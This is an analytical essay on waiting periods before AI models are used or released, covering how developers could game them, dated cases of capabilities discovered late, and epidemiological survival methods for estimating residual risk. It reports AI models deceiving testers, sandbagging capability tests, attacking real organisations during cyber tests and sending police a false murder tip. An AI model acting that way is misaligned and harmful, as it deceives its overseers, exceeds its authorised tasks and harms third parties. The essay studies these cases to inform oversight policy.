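In the version Wang prefers, each checkpoint has its own clock, which starts when the developer files a hash of the weights with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor can check that the deployed model is the registered one without keeping a copy of it. Developers would register and test checkpoints throughout training. Testers would learn things from early checkpoints that give them a head start on the last one, but it would still have to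 complete its own wait.

Anthropic's clock starts at the end of training. This is simpler but less exact, because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run. This starting point also doesn't guarantee testers any time. If outside testers receive a model on day 10 of a 14-day wait, they have four days before researchers can start using it.

### Ending on a date or on a condition

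A hold can end after a set number of days or when the developer has met a condition. Most developers' published safety policies use conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop deployment, or even development, if a dangerous capability appears before the developer has suitable protections.

OpenAI applied a condition of this sort to GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A fixed hold would not have helped,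 because the testers had already found the problem and waiting 30 days would not have changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Conditions work less well against a danger that nobody has found. If the condition is that the model passes its tests, a model with a hidden capability may meet it on the first day. A minimum period at least leaves time for someone to look for the capability in a new way.

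Whether conditions are met also depends on who judges them. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises OpenAI's rule for models that reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The rule requires development to stop until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The post calls this circular because OpenAI has never published the standard. A company committee could follow the procedure exactly and outsiders would still not know how safe the model was. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they make such a decision, an improvement that would take little effort.

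Lifland and colleagues see the same trade-off in government rules. Ideally, they would have independent assessors estimate the risk each company poses and require that risk to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that caught its model trying to corrupt the next one would then have to withdraw the offending model and fix the problem, whereas a fixed delay might only postpone the damage. But companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Rules based on ages and dates are cruder but much easier to check.

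A hold can combine a date with a condition, lasting for a minimum period and continuing if the condition is still unmet. Anthropic is delaying its next model this way. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and Constantin reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. The Apollo quarantine worked the same way. For a hold meant to find unknown capabilities, this combination seems better than a date or a condition alone, provided that the developer writes the condition down in advance.

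### Who can shorten or extend it

Under Executive Order 14409, the government can't extend the review against a developer's wishes. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government has other means, though. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, by mid-2026 it had used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable and had restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

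Anthropic alone decides how long it waits. Amodei has called the 14 days an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Because the rule is voluntary, the company could also shorten the delay, for example when a competitor has just released something better. Under the law Amodei proposes, however, government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.

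Wang proposes that a legislature set the length of the hold, and expects it to rise as models improve, because testers will need longer to find problems that arise only in long tasks or among many copies of a model. The auditor could release a checkpoint early only in an emergency, not because its test results were clean. Wang's example is a model that is already causing damage when its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. The auditor could authorise the patched version for that incident only, and the standards body or legislature would have to confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed time.

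### Where the numbers came from

None of the lengths in the table seems to be based on a published calculation. The 30 days in the US order came out of bargaining. A draft from May 2026 allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm that compared the texts. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that Trump rejected that draft on 21 May over concerns that it could weaken the US lead in AI. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, while BGR describes it as a maximum, like the 30 days in the signed order.

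Accounts of Amodei's proposal explain why he wants a wait but give no calculation for either 14 days or 60 to 90 days. Wang gives a reason for lengthening the wait over time but not for starting at 10 days. Lifland and colleagues call nine months a best guess. They used their forecasting model to project the effects of a nine-month wait, but this does not explain why they chose nine months over six or twelve.

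Twenty business days, a figure from guidance on testing, comes closest to having a derivation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives the same figure on the grounds that testers often need that long to complete the stages of evaluating a substantially new system. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes both.

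If a full evaluation of a new kind of model takes 20 business days, or four weeks, then Anthropic's 14 days and Wang's initial 10 days are both too short, since they contain only 10 and six to eight business days. Testing earlier checkpoints would make up some of the difference. The 20-day estimate covers only the time needed to run the planned tests, and discovering a capability that those tests miss may take much longer.

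### How developers could game the clock

A developer could avoid a hold by giving a new model an old name or presenting it as a minor update. Wang proposes basing coverage on capability, whatever the developer calls the model, and penalising a developer that says a model is exempt and later finds that it is not. Wang does not specify the size of the penalty, but it would have to exceed the value of the time saved, which could be a great deal of money for a leading company.

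If a hold covers models based on their capability, companies are tempted to make their models look weak. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies might have their models underperform on tests of AI research ability. They suggest further training, which Redwood Research examined as a remedy for sandbagging, and automated auditors that search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

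A developer could also avoid the hold by making small upgrades. For example, if a hold applied to any model that scored at least 5 points above its predecessor on some capability index, a developer could make four 4-point upgrades and gain 16 points without waiting. Wang closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second upgrade would be 8 points ahead and would trigger the hold. After that, every checkpoint in the family would need its own registration and wait.

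If the rule allowed any similar checkpoint to start the clock, a developer could register an early, weak one and swap in the finished model after the wait. Filing a hash for each checkpoint prevents this. But a hash covers only the weights, and the harness can matter as much, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on the puzzle games. A developer could finish the wait with a basic harness and then add a much better one without restarting the clock. The rule could require developers to register the harness along with the weights and run new tests after a major change to either.

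A developer could also let the hold run without doing much testing. Giving outside testers only brief access has a similar effect, even when the developer means well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A longer hold would have helped either group only if the developer had also given them the model sooner.

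Amodei's remedy is mandatory testing, together with evaluators inside the company who have access similar to an employee's and could see whether anyone was testing the model. The records that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* would help them check. A company would log all its computing work, including who ran each job, when, and on which model, and an outside auditor would verify the log. The auditor could see how much computing went into testing a held model and whether researchers had used the model for anything else. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. The logs would not show how good the testing was, so a hold also needs a list of tests that the developer has to complete.

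The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Much research serves both safety and capabilities, so a team could label capabilities work as safety research, sometimes sincerely. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. Lifland and colleagues would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them too easily. Their alternative is to allow safety research only on computing for which the company must publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing to improve its models would pay for work that also helped its competitors. Publication is the better option for a hold meant to find dangerous capabilities, because dropping every exemption would also stop the testing that the hold is meant to give time for.

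## Gathering evidence on how late capabilities are found

Epidemiologists estimate incubation periods from lists of dated cases, such as the 4,010 cases behind the WHO figures for Ebola in West Africa. A similar list for AI models would give the date each model became available for testing, the date someone showed that it could do more than people had thought, and what had changed in between. No such public list seems to exist, so the cases have to come from research papers, evaluation reports and company disclosures.

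### History: GPT-3 and the early techniques

OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models like GPT-3 solved far more arithmetic and reasoning problems when the prompt led them to write out their steps before answering. This technique needs no extra training, so anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tried it from the first day, but the paper appeared about 20 months later. In December 2021, 19 months after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI showed that the model answered questions better after further training to use a web browser.

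*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much such techniques add. Because benchmarks use different scales, the paper converts every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores p on a benchmark, and a technique raises its score to p\*. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated amount of computing needed to train a model that scores p\* without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the benchmark score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

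The estimates are usually lower limits. For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a small model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so tool use improved Toolformer's results on these tests as much as increasing its training computing more than 20-fold would have.

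Most of the techniques studied improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the computing in training would. For step-by-step prompting, the equivalent was more than 9 times on many benchmarks, although it made the model about ten times as expensive to run. For web browsing, it was more than 13 times on a question-answering test. For a program that picked the best of 100 candidate answers, it was more than 26 times on a mathematics test, at 200 times the running cost. So if a developer cleared a model without knowing about such a technique, the tests would in effect have covered a model trained with a fifth of the computing or less, at least on tasks where the technique helps.

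The techniques were also cheap to develop. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many people outside the large developers can afford that, so it is hard to predict who will find the next technique.

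Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also depend on the task. Training a model on examples of people following instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. The estimates show how much testers can miss, but not how long it takes someone to find what they missed.

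### Cases with dates

The table adds cases from 2024 to 2026 to the two from GPT-3. Most of the delays are upper limits, because the sources give the date of a report rather than the day someone first saw the result.

| Model | Available from | Stronger result reported | What changed | Delay | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | December 2021 | Further training to use a web browser | About 19 months | No |
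| GPT-3 class | May 2020 | January 2022 | Step-by-step prompting | About 20 months | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024, updated October 2024 | By December 2024 | A more elaborate harness | Up to 6 months | No |
| Frontier models of November 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | Larger computing budget per task | Up to 5 months | Yes, cyberattack skills |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Between February and May 2026 | May 2026 | Newer checkpoint | Under 4 months | Yes, cyberattack skills |
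| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | May 2026 | No limit on computing per task | Up to 2 months | Yes, cyberattack skills |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 2026 | Two settings switched on | Under a year | No, puzzle games |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports a score of about 33% with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the model. The better harnesses let the model do more or gave it more computing time. Many also included prior knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests, so part of the gain came from people's knowledge of this one test. A new harness might help less on a task that nobody had studied so closely.

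The best evidence on a hazardous capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers usually cap the computing a model can use on a task, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. The cap used to make little difference, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and Irregular, a security company, raised the cap for models released before and during November 2025. The newer models made good use of the extra tokens, and about 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

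Testers had kept the lower limit out of habit, not because of cost. It had been reasonable for older models but no longer was for new ones. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although a full evaluation needs many runs. AISI cautions that its samples were small and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* found larger gaps. AISI measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the time horizon on cyber tasks from around 40 minutes to around four hours. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The table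 omits these results because AISI doesn't date its retests of individual models.

A limit on tokens can hide some of a model's capabilities, as it did with GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of the six longest tasks in the institute's main cyber suite on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI knew that the limit understated what models could do but kept it to compare models over time. A developer using the same test to clear a model for release should choose a different limit because its purpose is different.

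Claude Mythos Preview fits the list less well because its weights changed between tests. After its first round of tests, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The newer checkpoint may have been more capable, in which case the later tests found a new capability rather than one that earlier tests had missed. AISI's simulated networks are also small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

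### A search that found little, and the gap in biology

In August 2025, the month it released the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI published a rare near-negative result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, because anyone who downloaded it could do the same. In cybersecurity, they also tried other kinds of training and several ways of choosing the best of many attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points or raised the model to the level of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

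The researchers attribute this to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training as an agent, which left little for training specifically on cyberattacks to add. This supports the view that developers have already drawn out most of the ability in areas close to coding. AISI's results suggest the opposite, but they come from newer models and a different method, which was to use more computing during each task. A negative result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

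In biology, OpenAI did find some improvement, mostly from training the model not to refuse and from giving it a browser. Neither method revealed a surprising hidden skill, and the researchers found the improvement around the time of release, so this case isn't a late discovery.

That leaves no biology case in the table. Late surprises of the kind AISI found may really be rarer in dangerous biology. More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and AISI suspects that it helps less where feedback is slow or noisy, as in a laboratory. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But the missing biology cases are weak evidence of safety because they could also have other explanations. Experiments with novices are slow and expensive to repeat, and a developer that found a better way to get help with a pathogen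 would have good reason not to publish it.

Some dangerous capabilities have no discovery date because nobody has tested for them. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train special versions of a model to see how capable it can become at one dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is one such test.

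### How long outside testers have had

These delays would be less worrying if most outside testers had a model for months before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the partly AI-researched list cited earlier for GPT-4.5, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed.

| Model | Released | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
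| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
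| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median of these eleven entries is eight days. The figures are rough, since some count days of access and others count days of work. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. The list also covers only cases where someone disclosed a duration, and the compiler warns that these may not be typical.

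Outside testers seem to have had longer with earlier models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 release, and outsiders tested versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch. Those periods cover whole testing campaigns, though, so individual testers may have had less time with the model.

Eight days is enough for many planned tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish benchmark comparisons within days, while tests of a specific bottleneck skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results raise questions. An outside group with a week can therefore run the tests it has prepared, but it has little time to study a surprising failure, build a better harness and try again. Some late capabilities would show up in that second attempt.

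### Harmful behaviour that companies noticed late

AI companies have also been slow to notice harmful things their models had already done. These delays belong in a separate list because they measure how well people monitor models, not how well people draw out their capabilities.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
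| Earliest of three other cases of unauthorised access during tests | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

In the Haiku case, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form there, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it.

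Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip and nine days after the company found it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police department called the delay "unacceptable". For the first 72 days, nobody at the company knew about the tip. Haiku 4.5 had also been on public release for nine months by July, so a hold before release would have had to last about nine months or more to cover the incident.

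Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions. The company withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This sensible precaution makes it harder for outsiders to work out when such cases happened.

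The two older entries come from cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they attacked real organisations. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment. That prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July, and it had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks either.

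That review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The evidence was already in Anthropic's logs when it released Opus 4.6 in February, so a longer hold would have helped only if someone had used the time to read those logs.

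Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A tester running this exercise would probably have seen the problem on the first or second try. The behaviour went unnoticed because nobody had thought of the exercise, not because it was rare.

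METR's investigation of these incidents will run for at least eight weeks. It had about one week to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release.

### Why the cases do not give a distribution

The seven dated cases are too few, and too closely related, to support an estimate of what share of dangerous capabilities people find after 30 or 90 days. Two concern GPT-3, and three come from AISI's cyber tests. Only the three AISI cases involve a hazardous capability, and in one of them the model had changed.

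The starting dates are unclear too. A hold begins when a model is ready for testing, but developers usually announce only the release date. For GPT-4, the two dates could be around seven months apart, since OpenAI was already recruiting outside testers in August 2022. Counting from release therefore underestimates how long a capability took to find, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

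The end date can be just as arbitrary, because there may be no clear point at which a capability appears. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer that treats 10% as dangerous would record an earlier discovery than one that waits for 25%, even if both ran the same experiments.

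Publication bias also affects the list. Researchers are more likely to publish a technique that triples a score than a retest of an old model that finds nothing new. If nobody has reported a late discovery for a model, there may have been nothing to find, nobody may have looked, or the developer may have found something and kept quiet. Nobody knows how many models have nothing to find, and the residual risk depends partly on that number, as it did on the number of uninfected contacts for Ebola.

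The delays in the first table fall from 20 months to less than six. Discovery may have become much faster, since far more people now study each new model, but the fall could also arise because recent models have been out for less time. A model released in April 2026 cannot have a recorded delay of more than eight months by December, however long the real delays turn out to be. Statisticians can correct for missing long delays, but not reliably with so few cases.

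The list shows that long delays happen. A nine-month hold, the longest of the current proposals, would have ended well before either GPT-3 discovery. The list doesn't show how often a hazardous capability in a current model would be found that late.

Developers could produce better data without waiting years. They could take models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 whose weights they still have, apply each later technique in order of appearance, and record when each model would have crossed a fixed danger line. They would also have to record which models never crossed it. AISI's comparison of older and newer models with the same large token budgets is a small step in this direction. The results would still miss techniques not yet invented. They might also understate how much capability remains undiscovered in a current model, because the older models in AISI's comparison gained less from extra computing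 than the newer ones.

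## Estimating the risk left after a clean hold

A developer whose testers have found nothing by the end of a hold has to decide how reassured to be, even without good data on past discoveries. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen, can be used to estimate the remaining risk from two guesses: how likely the model was to have a dangerous capability in the first place, and how quickly testers would have found it. Nobody can make either guess well yet, but the calculation shows how much each one matters.

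### Curves for discovery times

Suppose many models each have a dangerous capability, and testers start work on all of them on day 0. F(t) is the share of those capabilities that testers have found by day t. It starts at 0 and never falls. S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the share still hidden. Statisticians call S(t) the survival function because in medical studies it is often the share of patients still alive. If testers have found 30 of 100 capabilities by the end of day 14, then F(14) is 0.3 and S(14) is 0.7.

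The hazard rate is the chance that testers find a capability in the next short interval, given that they have not found it yet. If 70 capabilities are still hidden and testers find two of them on day 15, the hazard that day is 2 in 70, or about 2.9%. In symbols, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F(t) rises.

A constant hazard h gives the exponential curve from the Ebola estimates, S(t) = e^(−ht). If the capability is still hidden, testers are as likely to find it on the hundredth day as on the first. This would be accurate if testers picked ideas at random from an endless supply. Real testers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard probably falls over time, and the capabilities still hidden after the early weeks tend to be hard to find. If so, each further week without a discovery is weaker evidence of safety than the one before.

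### The shape of incubation periods

In March 1914, 93 people caught typhoid from contaminated spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California. Because they had all eaten the same meal, investigators knew when each infection began. *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods* reports that symptoms appeared 3 to 29 days later, most often after 6 days. This pattern, with most cases early and a few very late, is typical of incubation periods.

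In 1950 the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell compared the incubation periods of twelve diseases in *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease*, which Jane Coulter summarised for the Milbank Memorial Fund. The incubation periods fitted a bell curve only roughly, but their logarithms almost always fitted one better. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution. A lognormal incubation period is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

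A lognormal curve is defined by two numbers, the median and what Sartwell called the dispersion factor, which is the antilogarithm of the standard deviation of the logarithms. *Incubation periods of viral gastroenteritis* explains that about two-thirds of cases fall between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. Sartwell's medians ranged from 2.3 hours for bacterial food poisoning to 105 days for serum hepatitis. In all but one of the series, the dispersion factors varied far less, from 1.14 for chickenpox to 1.58 for typhoid.

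Because of this regularity, a health official who knows only the median for a new disease can make a decent guess about the slow cases. Even with a dispersion factor of 1.58, about 99% of cases appear within three times the median. AI developers can't estimate late discoveries this way, because nobody knows whether discovery times have a similar spread from one capability to the next.

The lognormal rule also has exceptions in medicine. Nishiura (2007), in *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*, notes that researchers have never fully established why the rule should hold, and that it fits slowly progressing diseases poorly. In temperate countries, the incubation period of *Plasmodium vivax* malaria has two peaks, at roughly 2 and 50 weeks. Doctors who watched a group of infected people for ten weeks would see new cases stop and might reasonably think the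 danger was over. Discovery times for AI capabilities could easily have two peaks too, one for techniques that testers already know and another for techniques that someone invents a year later.

### Estimating a curve from uncertain dates

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, estimated incubation periods for people who could not say when they had caught the virus. They searched news and public health reports for cases outside Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, and found 181 with usable dates. Of these, 161 had recently travelled to or lived in Wuhan, the province's capital.

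For most cases, the researchers took the whole stay in Wuhan as the period in which infection could have happened. If a traveller was there from 10 to 15 January and fell ill on 18 January, the incubation period was between three and eight days. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means that a time is known only to lie within some range. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the middle of each range because it can bias the result.

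Lauer and colleagues kept the whole range of possible exposure times. For a given lognormal curve, they could calculate the probability that each person, given their exposure window, would fall ill when they did. They multiplied these probabilities across all the cases to score the curve, and their best estimate was the median and dispersion factor with the highest score. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the curve to many random resamples of their cases.

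They estimated a median incubation period of 5.1 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 5.8 days and a dispersion factor of 1.52, so about two-thirds of cases would take between 3.4 and 7.8 days. They expected 97.5% of people who developed symptoms to do so within 11.5 days, with a much wider interval of 8.2 to 15.6 days. The length of a quarantine depends on the slow cases, and the sample included only a few.

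Lauer and colleagues expected 101 of every 10,000 symptomatic cases to develop symptoms after day 14, and they could not rule out 482. The best-fitting curve alone gives about 80. The figure of 101 is an average over the plausible curves, and it is higher because some of them have much longer tails, which add more late cases than the short-tailed curves remove. A developer estimating residual risk should likewise average over the plausible curves, because using only the best-fitting one will tend to make a long hold look safer than it is.

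Later data from China suggested a much longer tail. *The incubation period of COVID-19*, which covered 11,545 patients, found that 10.2% had incubation periods of more than 14 days and 2.1% of more than 21 days. For more than a third of these patients, the researchers had to infer when symptoms began from the date of treatment or diagnosis, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the mean was close to seven days however they dated the symptoms. Errors in the exposure dates might explain some of it. Still, the share of late cases was ten times as large as in a careful early estimate, which is a reason for caution about a tail fitted to 181 cases, and for more caution about one fitted to the seven dated AI cases.

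The same method would work for AI models. If testers ran a set of tests on day 10 and again on day 40, and only the later round revealed a capability, the record should give a range of 10 to 40 days. An uncertain start date can be a range too.

### The slow cases missing from the record

Early data on AIDS, the disease caused by HIV, showed how badly a dataset can mislead when it covers only a few years. People infected through blood transfusions were especially useful to researchers because the date of the transfusion was also the date of infection. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses a CDC dataset of 295 such people, all diagnosed with AIDS between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in mid-1984 could be included only if AIDS developed within about two years, so the dataset would miss a person infected on the same day who stayed well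 for eight.

This is right truncation, in which cases with long delays are missing because they have not happened yet. The average of the recorded delays is then too short, even if every record is accurate. As the slower cases occur and are recorded, the average rises even though the disease has not changed.

Published estimates of the incubation period of AIDS varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, reported a mean of 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. An earlier statistical analysis had given 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher calculation had given 15. Even with several more years of data, Downs, Ancelle-Park and colleagues (1991), in *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe*, found that the median for adults ranged from 6.5 to 11 years depending on the type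 of curve they assumed.

The effect of truncation is clearer for COVID-19, because *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same 65 cases with and without a correction for it. The correction raised the mean incubation period by about a third, from 3.49 to 4.69 days, but it raised the share of cases that took longer than 14 days twelvefold, from 0.06% to 0.75%. A quarantine designed to catch 99% of cases would have lasted 10 days on the uncorrected figures and 14 on the corrected ones.

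The bias was large because infections were growing fast. Most of the people in the data had caught the virus recently, and recent infections could appear in the data only if the delay was short. Charniga and colleagues report that ignoring truncation can cut the estimated mean by up to half when an epidemic grows quickly and the delays are long. Lists of AI discoveries probably have both problems, because developers release more models each year and some of the known delays are longer than a year.

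An invented example shows how far off a simple average could be. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate over one year, every model has a hidden capability, and finding it takes 12 months on average with a constant hazard. By the end of the year, developers will have found about 37% of the capabilities, with an average delay of only 3.4 months. Even with accurate records, a developer who used that figure to plan a hold would underestimate the average time to discovery by a factor of 3.5.

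To correct for truncation, statisticians compare each recorded delay only with the delays that could have been recorded by the same date. For a model released eight months ago, they use the chance of its recorded delay given that discovery took less than eight months. But many different curves fit well up to month eight, and the recent cases provide no data on what happens after that.

Better record-keeping would avoid part of the problem. If a developer registers every model when testing starts, a model with no dangerous capability found after 50 days is recorded as having a discovery time of more than 50 days, if there is anything to discover. This is right censoring, which is much less harmful than truncation because the analyst knows that the unfinished case exists. A list compiled only from published discoveries is truncated because it omits such models.

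### Models that may have nothing to find

Most survival analysis methods assume that the event will eventually happen to everyone. That is true of death, but many AI models may have no dangerous capability. Cancer researchers have a similar problem, since some patients who are well today will relapse and others never will. Mixture cure models divide the population into these two groups, in effect giving the cured group an infinite survival time. *No cure for cure models* traces these models to work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage.

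For AI, let p be the probability, before testing starts, that a model has the dangerous capability. The share of models in which testers have found nothing by day t is then (1 − p) + pS(t), where 1 − p is the share without the capability and pS(t) is the share that have it but whose testers have missed it so far.

Discovery looks much slower than it is when the analysis doesn't allow for models that have no dangerous capability. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* warns that standard models can underestimate the hazard for people who are still at risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI models have a dangerous capability and testers find it in 10 of them within 30 days. An analyst who assumed that all 100 had one, and that the hazard was constant, would estimate a median discovery time of 197 days, but the true median for the 20 is 30 days.

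Estimating p from the data requires long follow-up, because patients who will relapse later at first look the same as cured patients. On a graph of the share of patients who have not relapsed, a long flat stretch at the end suggests that the remaining patients are cured. *A Comparison between Cure Model and Recursive Partitioning*, a study of breast cancer patients, explains that the height of this plateau is a good estimate of the cured share only if follow-up has been long enough.

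AIDS research shows how little a short follow-up can reveal. *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS* (Lui, Darrow and Rutherford, 1988) used data on 84 men whose year of infection was known. Its best estimate was that 99% of infected men would develop AIDS, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 38% to 100%, so the data couldn't rule out that most infected men would never develop it.

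Follow-up on an AI model may also stop for reasons unrelated to safety. People lose interest in a model when a better one comes out, usually within months. If nobody studies the old model any more, its record stays clean, and people can easily mistake it for a model with no dangerous capabilities to find.

### The residual-risk formula

The residual risk after t quiet days is the share of quiet models that still have a hidden capability:

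residual risk = pS(t) / (1 − p + pS(t))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, so p is 0.2, and testers find three-quarters of these capabilities within 60 days. Removing those 150 models leaves 850 in which testers found nothing, and 50 of those still have a dangerous capability. The residual risk is 50 in 850, or 5.9%.

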